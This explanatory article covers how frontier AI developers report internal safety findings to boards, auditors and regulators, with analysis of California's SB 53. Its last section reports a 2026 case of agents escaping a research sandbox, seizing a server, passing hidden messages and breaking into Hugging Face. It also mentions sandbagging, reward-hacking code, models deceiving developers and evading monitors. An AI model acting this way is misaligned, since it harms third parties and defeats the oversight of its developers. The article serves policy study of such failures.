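# Disclosure of internal safety audit results by AI developers to regulators and shared bodies

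## What internal safety audits find and who can be told

AI companies test their own systems, watch how staff use them and investigate when something goes wrong. An *internal safety audit*, in the broad sense, is any structured check of this kind, including risk assessments and reviews of safeguards. Disclosure means passing the results to someone outside the team that produced them, whether the company's own board, a government, an outside auditor, a competitor or the public. It matters most for *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

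Frontier developers are usually the first to learn of a danger because they use their models before anyone else does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Models in internal use may run without the safety filters the public version has, and they often have access to company code and training systems. California, New York and the European Union have rules that affect internal use, but developers keep wide discretion over what to report, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on it.

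### What the checks produce

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Some cover broad fields such as mathematics, software engineering or AI research, while others cover narrower skills, such as finding security holes or recognising that a test is under way. For biology and chemistry, testers try to measure *uplift*, the help a model gives beyond what people could get from public models. A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, since models can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

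Testers run safeguard tests to check whether the protections around a capable model work. They write *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past the model's refusals, and see whether filters and monitoring systems catch the output.

A risk assessment of internal use combines such results into a judgement. Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a *safety case*, a structured argument that internal use is acceptably safe, by examining means, motive and opportunity. Developers would assess whether the model could do serious harm, whether it shows any inclination to (for instance, in staged situations where it appears to be unobserved), and whether its permissions and the monitoring around it would give it the chance. The same questions apply to employees who might misuse the model. Delaney and colleagues say a change that seriously undermines the argument should trigger a new report within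 14 days, with quarterly reports as a backstop. By their standard, internal use should add no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available systems already pose. This standard is practical, but it loosens as public systems become more dangerous.

Control reviews check whether staff followed the company's procedures. Delaney and colleagues record that Anthropic has at least twice accidentally trained models against their *chains of thought*, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of bad intent. A capability score would not have revealed this mistake, which could teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning. Mythos Preview was among the models affected, and Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the error had changed that model's reasoning.

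Finally, incident logs record what systems did in real use. Delaney and colleagues would deliberately set a low threshold for entries. The log would include attempts at unauthorised actions, even failed ones, and code that a model wrote to pass a test without doing the job.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

An audit of the organisation tests whether the company ran the right model evaluations, interpreted them honestly and then did what its rules required. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that developers lack a team to do this. In corporate governance, an *internal audit function* is a team, independent of senior management, that evaluates how a company manages risk and reports directly to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

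The idea of internal safety audits comes from the Three Lines Model. The first line builds the product and is responsible for its risks. The second line consists of specialists, such as compliance staff, who support and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line and takes no part in core operations. This arrangement helps outside directors, who work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they oversee. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment.

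OpenAI's directors made a complaint of this sort when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that Altman was back within four days and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Schuett grants that nobody can tell what an internal audit function would have changed. The episode suggests that a board needs power as well as information.

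Schuett proposes that internal auditors look for dangerous capabilities that nobody tested, and sit in when staff with a stake in a release discuss worrying results. They would also check compliance with the developer's *safety framework*, its published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. Pausing a model is expensive, so the people who decide whether safeguards are adequate have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Auditors could attend their meetings, interview staff, read the documents and take reports from employees who fear retaliation.

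*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides internal audits into three levels. Model-level audits examine dangerous capabilities and the validity of the tests for them. System-level audits cover the safeguards and processes around the model, such as access controls, logging and incident response. Governance-level audits cover who may approve or stop a release. Findings about models become outdated fastest, because both models and attacks on them change. Findings about governance last longer but can stop reflecting how the technical systems actually work. Equifax, the credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

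Under professional standards, internal auditors should have access to whatever they need. At a frontier developer, that could include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), security logs and interviews in which staff admit to working around a control. An audit file based on this material would help a thief or saboteur, so Gomez and colleagues propose tiers of access, secure rooms and time-limited sessions. If the company still withholds technical evidence, they want the auditors to claim only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

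Some weaknesses of internal audits would remain under any access rule. Schuett warns that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors and that few people know both auditing and AI. When he revised his article in 2024, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to have an internal team that checks its controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. On paper this comes close to Schuett's design, but an internal team that answers to the executives whose work it checks would fall short of it.

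### Seven recipients and one invented finding

Outside the team that made a finding, the closest recipient is the developer's board. Next is an *external auditor*, an independent organisation with non-public access to check safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four such organisations, but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes one outside researcher as saying that only two seemed free to talk to employees. A regulator can compel answers if the law allows it. A *government testing institute*, such as the UK AI Security Institute, runs its own tests, usually by agreement with the developer. A *shared body* pools information from several firms or states. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*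 reports that the three companies hope to launch their own new standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. The furthest recipients are rival developers and the public.

Suppose a developer sends an unreleased model 50 requests for help with a dangerous biological procedure. The model refuses 47 times and gives dangerous help 3 times. A full report would contain the requests, the answers, the grading method, the safeguards in place and the results of any fixes. A summary might read "3 failures in 50 biological misuse tests; filters since strengthened". A bare conclusion might read "the model meets our safety standard", and the developer could also disclose nothing.

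| Recipient | Full report | Summary | Bare conclusion | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Grounds to delay release, if directors can follow the biology | Enough to question managers | Managers are satisfied | No sign of a risk that directors must oversee |
| External auditor | Enough to regrade the answers and rerun the test | A figure to compare with the safety framework | A claim without evidence | Nothing, unless its access covers the test records |
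| Regulator | Evidence on whether the developer kept its own rules | A reason to demand the full report | The developer's opinion | The same as if nobody had run the test |
| Government testing institute | Enough to reproduce the failures and look for them in other models | Where to aim its own tests | No lead | It finds the weakness itself or misses it |
| Shared body | Material for a common test | One entry in a count across firms | Nothing to pool | A gap that may look like safety |
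| Rivals | How to check their own models, along with some of the developer's methods | A warning to look | The developer is content to proceed | No warning, so they may release the same flaw |
| Public | Possibly the wording that produced dangerous help | A figure to hold against the company's claims | Reassurance to take on trust | No reason to ask |

Three failures in 50 requests is a rate of 6 percent, but if the requests are a fair sample of what users might ask, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 17 percent. Even no failures in 50 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 percent. If each attempt independently had a 6 percent chance of producing a dangerous answer, a user who tried 12 times would have a better than even chance of getting at least one. The three failures might instead share a single trick that works every time. These cases need different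 fixes, and a reader can tell them apart only with the full report.

More detail is better in a report to a testing institute but can be worse in one to the public. Delaney and colleagues handle this by splitting the document. Regulators get a report as complete as reasonably possible, and the public gets a redacted summary. Material on insider threats goes into a separate confidential annex, since a description of how a company watches its staff would help a disloyal employee. They also raise a newer concern, that a misbehaving AI system might read what a company publishes about its safeguards. California's law on internal use requires less than this, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), because companies submit confidential risk summaries without the underlying evaluation data.

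Delaney and colleagues also want developers to explain what they leave out. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, did so in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5, stating that the model's limited ability to act on its own made certain sabotage tests unnecessary. Without such an explanation, readers cannot tell whether a test was skipped for a reason, forgotten, or run and its result hidden.

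### The "Responsible Reporting" framework

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) set out an early plan for who should receive what information. Google DeepMind employed or hosted three of its ten authors. The paper proposes that developers report to governments and to one another. Independent experts in universities and civil society would receive much of the same information and advise governments on what to ask for.

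The plan sorts information by commercial sensitivity. Details of development and deployment, such as training data, computing power and planned uses, go only to governments. Information on risks, harms and mitigations goes to governments, participating developers and the experts. "Risks and harms" covers test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses. Under a reciprocity rule, developers receive information from other companies only if they contribute their own. Governments, in effect, also have to qualify, by showing that they can keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and stay impartial. The plan anticipates that governments will need time to build these abilities, and suggests that specialist agencies, for biosecurity or cybersecurity, might be the best recipients in their own fields.

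The paper's sorting is hard to apply to the invented finding. Under its biosecurity appendix, results of biological risk tests go to all three kinds of recipient, so rivals would learn of the 3 failures. A list of all the biology-related training data goes only to governments, but decisions about whether to train on papers about dangerous biology count as mitigations, which rivals also receive. A developer that traced the failures to a particular set of papers could therefore classify the explanation as either training data or a mitigation. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and decline to draw a precise line, so the developer, who has the most to gain from secrecy, makes the choice.

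### Reasons to disclose and reasons to hold back

The framework is based on three benefits of reporting. Reporting alerts others to a risk, including companies whose models may share it. It can improve practice, because developers learn from one another's failures and careless ones face more scrutiny. It also gives policymakers information about the technology that they cannot get from outside, which matters most for threats such as biological weapons, where governments may have knowledge and powers that companies lack. All three benefits depend on someone acting on the report, so a regulator without biologists would gain little from the 50 transcripts.

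Sharing details can also do harm. A dangerous answer from a model can leak if a regulator's inbox is insecure, and each extra recipient adds another place it can leak from. Test methods and incident records can also reveal trade secrets to competitors by showing how a model works. Developers can reduce both risks by choosing recipients and details carefully. Kolt and colleagues propose sending some findings only to selected parts of government, and removing the developer's name from reports to rivals and outside experts, though the tests described may still identify the developer. Delaney and colleagues think confidentiality alone does not justify withholding important safety information from a regulator with the legal authority to receive it.

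Liability is harder to manage, because the recipient best able to act on a finding may also be the one that sues. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". Wherever the state got its list, lawyers at other developers will have noticed that a plaintiff can turn an incident log into a list of allegations. As one remedy, Kolt and colleagues suggest a legal safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from what they report. But such a rule could also shelter a company from the consequences of negligence it admits to.

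The objection about candour is the most fundamental because it concerns whether the finding will exist at all. Kolt and colleagues concede that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Researchers may also resist auditors who could expose flaws in their work, especially if they face personal liability. In the invented case, a tester who expects trouble from 3 failures could grade the answers more generously or stop after the first 10 requests. Penalties for misreporting would not catch a tester who stopped early, because the report on those 10 requests would be accurate, so someone must also be able to ask why there were only 10.

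## California's confidential reports on internal use

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, already requires the largest AI developers to report to a state agency on the dangers of models they use internally. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that requires transparency but gives the state little control.

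### Who is covered and what they publish

The act calls a company a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach the threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must report on internal use, so a start-up with billions from investors but few sales would be exempt.

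Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", the act's name for a safety framework. It must explain how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, use outside assessors and protect unreleased models from theft. It must also explain how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers have to follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

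When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer's report can contain little more than the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets or security details if they describe the kind of material they removed and why.

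The act requires transparency reports only for models that a company deploys, which means making them available to a third party. Lending a model to an outside evaluator does not count. A model that only the developer's own staff use needs no transparency report, even if they use it for a year. The confidential summaries are meant to cover this period of internal use.

The reports need to cover only "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

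### One assessment's route to the state

A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models. For example, if a developer gives its engineers a new model with access to company code and training systems, and its safety team writes a 60-page assessment of what could go wrong, the developer has to submit a summary but not the full document.

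The act requires a summary of "any" assessment, so a company that assessed nothing would have nothing to summarise. The act also sets no minimum content for an assessment and no deadline for carrying one out. The main protection against these gaps is the published framework. The company must follow its own description of how it assesses internal use, so the strength of this protection depends largely on how specific that description is.

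Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer specifies "another reasonable schedule" and informs Cal OES in writing. The act does not require the office to agree to that schedule. On the quarterly schedule, a summary of the January assessment might not arrive until the end of March. A model with a lead time like Mythos Preview's could go from first internal use to public announcement between two filings. The act also calls for written updates "as appropriate" but does not define when an update is appropriate.

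The developer files through a secure portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Residents cannot obtain the summary under the California Public Records Act, the law that normally lets them request government documents. The legislature stated that releasing such material could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

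The act gives Cal OES few instructions about what to do with the summaries of internal use. The office must review developers' incident reports, but the act does not require it to review the summaries. The office and the attorney general may share incident reports and employees' complaints with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. That provision does not mention the summaries.

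From January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The attorney general must do the same for employees' complaints. Neither report has to cover internal-use summaries, so the public would learn nothing of the January assessment unless the danger turned into an incident. Even then, the incident would appear only as part of a total. Because so few companies meet the thresholds, Cal OES may have to keep even the totals vague to preserve anonymity.

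### When a danger becomes a critical safety incident

Incident reporting is quicker and applies to every frontier developer. The act lists four classes of *critical safety incident*. The right-hand column gives invented cases that would fall outside each class.

| Class | What must happen | A case outside the class |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of model weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results | Spies steal the weights and nobody has yet come to harm |
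| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | A model's unsupervised cyberattack causes $900 million in damage and no injuries |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury | A model breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody |
| Deception of the developer | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it |

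Deception is the only class that does not require actual harm. It also leaves the most to the developer's judgement, since staff who find that a model concealed its actions must decide whether this was deceptive and whether it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. California said that the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, another AI company, did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

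A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use. Adding later findings is optional. Since the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that misses an incident because of poor monitoring might never have to report it.

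A large developer that misses a required report, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

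### The late amendments

Lawmakers weakened the bill in its final weeks. *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes they made to satisfy opponents. They replaced public disclosure of assessments of internal models with confidential summaries. They narrowed certain incident classes to events that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic, however, supported the bill.

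Two earlier changes did not clearly weaken the bill. A previous version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also analysed, set the threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 deaths and sent incident reports to the attorney general. The final act lowered the threshold and sent the reports to a disaster agency. Companies may be more candid with an agency that cannot sue them, but the act allows the agency to pass the reports on, so the attorney general can evidently see them too.

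Delaney and colleagues propose a nearly complete report for regulators and a redacted one for the public. For internal use, California's amendments removed the public version without giving the regulator the nearly complete one. If the assessments had stayed public, outside researchers could at least have compared companies and noticed which tests a company had skipped.

### How much a summary could hold

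The act does not specify what the summary must contain. Jacob Charnock and three co-authors suggest what to include in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They focus on models that do privileged work, such as writing training code or evaluating other models. Some of these models are also sold to the public but pose different risks inside the company because of what they can access there. The proposals fall into four categories.

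| Category | What developers would disclose | Risks of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, scores on AI research tasks, the share of internal computing they use | Rivals learn of a new model early, or speed up their own AI research in response |
| Usage | Tasks, how long models work without human steering, the share of changes to training systems that experts review | Rivals copy the workflow, and light human oversight attracts criticism |
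| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls, attempts to defeat them, results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade the controls, and poor results damage the company's reputation |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, how the company responds to worrying behaviour | Companies avoid looking for faults they would have to publish, or cite a rival's weaker rules to excuse their own |

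Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outside experts. They admit that confidentiality cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate. Charnock and colleagues prioritise four disclosures for companies that cannot answer everything: the worrying behaviours the company monitors and its planned responses, the gap between internal and public capabilities, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews.

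A one-page summary could cover all four. For the January model, it might say that the model succeeds at hacking tasks that the company's public models fail and works for up to eight hours without supervision. It might also say that experts review 30 percent of the model's changes to training code, and that monitors missed 4 of 40 staged attempts to evade them. An official who read this would know what to ask next, but not whether the 40 attempts were realistic, who graded them or whether the 4 misses had a common cause. Another company might write only that it had assessed the risk from internal use and considered it low, and the act has no rule on the summary's contents that clearly forbids this.

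The difference matters because outsiders can find problems that a description leaves out. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A summary could accurately state that Anthropic monitors its agents without revealing these vulnerabilities.

SB 53's confidentiality rules remove much of the case for filing only a short summary. Most of the risks in the table arise when rivals, attackers or the public read the material, and none of these groups can lawfully obtain a filing from Cal OES. A filing could still leak or cause the company regulatory trouble, but neither risk justifies withholding the full assessment from the few officials cleared to read the summary.

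### "Trust but verify"

The act contains no routine check on whether a summary is accurate. It does not give Cal OES the power to demand the underlying assessment, interview the people who wrote it or test the model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside the company can examine the evidence.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while delay leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier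 AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The Carnegie team knows the field from both government and industry, since one writer now works at Cal OES, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

The act relies on developers to report truthfully and provides few ways to verify what they report. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A summary can also be truthful without mentioning tests that the developer never ran. Developers that redact a published document must keep the unredacted copy for five years, but no comparable rule requires them to keep the assessment behind a confidential summary. The attorney general can sue, but first needs some reason to suspect a violation.

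Charnock and colleagues also argue that developers have little incentive to mislead, because their reports create a written record that could later be used against them. This argument works well for published frameworks, which any researcher can compare with a company's conduct, but less well for internal-use summaries, because the people most likely to notice an error cannot read them.

It is also doubtful that SB 53 has produced useful evidence. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to propose stronger rules, including reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and CalMatters presents the order as a response to publicly known hacks by AI agents. Confidential filings may have influenced officials without outsiders knowing, but the known push for reform came from events missed by the required reports.

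Singer and colleagues call the act a first step and want California to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. As a first step, the act has achieved something, because a large developer that breaks its own safety framework now breaks the law. But the state still has to trust that developers' internal-use summaries are accurate.

### Employees as a second channel

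An employee may know that a summary is wrong when Cal OES has no way to find out. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not stop them from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues with power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The second ground is more useful against a misleading summary because the employee does not have to show that anyone is in danger.

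Large developers must also run an internal channel through which employees can raise concerns anonymously. The company has to update the person who raised the concern every month and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, though a report does not go to any officer or director accused in it. This could give a board information that senior managers do not control. Schuett proposed internal auditors to address the same reliance on senior managers. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

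These protections are narrow. They do not cover an engineer who notices a dangerous model but does not work on risk. California's older whistleblower law still protects that engineer when reporting a violation of law, but not every serious danger is illegal. The late amendments removed protection for contractors. The list of recipients does not include journalists, outside auditors or Cal OES, though the office's portal accepts incident reports from the public. An employee can expose a misleading summary only after seeing it, and the company has no duty to show it to the staff whose work it describes.

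### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely matches SB 53 on internal use. The provisions that Charnock and colleagues cite also require confidential quarterly risk summaries, and they require frameworks to address models that circumvent oversight, in nearly the same words as California's law. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) finds that the two laws differ in minor but meaningful ways and that their convergence matters more.

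Illinois has joined them with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a fair argument against prescribing particular tests, but not against letting a regulator see the results of the tests a company chose.

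Similar laws make compliance cheaper because a developer can adapt a single quarterly summary for both California and New York, but the similarity alone does not give either state more information. California's provision on passing reports to other authorities does not expressly mention regulators in other states. If each state publishes only anonymous totals, readers may be unable to tell whether two totals include the same incident.

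A federal law could change these arrangements. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the frontier-model provisions of a draft bill in Congress closely track the three state laws, though the bill's prospects are uncertain. SB 53 already allows Cal OES to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, even one that requires no report to California. A developer that chose this route could satisfy state law without reporting incidents to the state.

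### Enforcement and the record so far

California has published little about how the system works in practice. In May 2026 the Cal OES page explained how to file but gave no count of filings, and the first annual incident report is not due until 2027.

The state's main legal action over AI safety is its suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Bonta filed on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the grounds are public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law. Both are much older than SB 53. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. For a company of OpenAI's size, those remedies could cost far more than a $1 million penalty.

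If the suit's allegations are true, Attorney General Rob Bonta still could not get basic facts about incidents inside a major developer more than a year after SB 53 became law. Bonta alleges that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing the news site CyberScoop, reports his claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and works constructively with his office. No court has tested the allegations.

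Newsom ordered the reforms in September, the same week as the lawsuit. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes proposals to shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, widen the range of reportable incidents and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, a fact about internal use that the current summaries can omit.

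A shorter deadline would not help with dangers that never become incidents. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency, describes a more important proposal for those dangers, under which licensed outside verifiers would give state regulators unredacted findings. Regulators could then compare these findings with a developer's own summary. All of these changes need new legislation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's request that SB 53 require developers to monitor models in training and testing for potential serious incidents, but in the quoted passage OpenAI does not ask for a duty to report what the monitoring finds.

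## The 2026 containment failures: what developers knew and whom they told

In late May 2026, some OpenAI staff noticed AI agents, models that act on their own through software tools, reaching the internet from a research environment meant to block access to it. About six weeks later, agents from the same environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to tell California about either event. The fullest dated record is OpenAI's own *Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August.

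### What OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in

The agents got out by exploiting flaws in a shared internal server that supplied them with software. The table shows who learned of their behaviour at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team, at about this time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to agents in a hacking test | On-call responders, who let the test continue |
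| 5 July | Agents turn out to have taken over the shared server | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the flaw they used | JFrog, which makes the server software |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert shows unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI's incident responders |
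| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | The public |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives a talk at Black Hat, a security conference | Security specialists |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside reviewers publish reports | The public, now including the events of May and June |

OpenAI mentions the May observation in one sentence and does not identify the team or say whom it told. The team may have seen only a small part of the activity. On 26 May, agents were also using Hugging Face accounts whose owners had accidentally exposed their credentials online, and the agents wrote files to Hugging Face's site. OpenAI does not claim that anyone noticed this activity at the time, and it has found no evidence connecting it to the July attack.

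The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse. Responders traced an alert to a hacking test and found that the agents were using the server to leave messages for one another, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The test did not call for agents to communicate, so the messages should have prompted someone to ask what else the agents were doing. The staff had some reason for their advice, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, and doing so will set off security alerts.

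A week later, late on 4 July, the server failed. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained full administrative control of it, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next morning. OpenAI's responders had found the message board in June, but according to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that point that it existed or why it mattered.

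Information had therefore stopped circulating inside OpenAI before anyone had to decide whether to tell a regulator. A report from the company's leaders on 6 July would have described a compromised server but not the agents' cooperation. The incident log that Delaney and colleagues recommend, which would include failed attempts, might have helped. Its first entry could have been for 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to get online.

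OpenAI made the only prompt disclosure in this period, to JFrog. Security teams have long reported software flaws privately to the company that can fix them, so OpenAI knew whom to contact and what to send. It had no equally established procedure for reporting a model's misbehaviour. OpenAI now concedes that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is writing rules on who must be told and who may stop a test. The most severe alerts are to reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

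OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but on 27 June staff already had an alert and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI puts it more mildly, granting that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

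### Conflicting dates and accounts

Accounts of the case start on different days because they describe different events. OpenAI's narrative begins on 8 May, with the failed attempt to get online, but the list of key events in the same document starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote an unexpected file to the server. The outside reviewers started from 7 July. California says the attack on Hugging Face itself lasted about two and a half days, which fits OpenAI's dates of 11 to 13 July. The most important date for disclosure is 26 May, because OpenAI says its staff first noticed something around then.

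Accounts also differ on how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have become aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's account, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. Two days later, OpenAI's own alert set off an investigation that found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

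*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives much the same account, based on the Black Hat talk. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's investigation therefore began with its own alert, and Hugging Face's evidence established the connection. The state's shorter version is also generous to OpenAI in one respect, because if the company had known nothing until Hugging Face called, nobody could blame it for ignoring what its staff saw in May and June.

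OpenAI went public within about a day of making the connection. OpenAI (2026) presented its 21 July announcement as a partnership with Hugging Face to deal with the incident. The company deserves credit for speed, though it had little to gain by waiting, because Hugging Face's investigators already had the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence and could probably have identified its owner themselves.

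The first announcement was incomplete, and OpenAI added to it over the following weeks. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI reported limited use of four accounts on outside services and explained that Astra, its next major model, was not involved. Dubach seems right to argue that such changes are no sign of failure as long as the company dates them, since readers can then see what it knew and when. The larger omission was the history of May and June. Anyone who read only the July announcement would have thought the break-in was sudden, although staff had seen agents getting online weeks earlier.

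### What the outside reviewers examined

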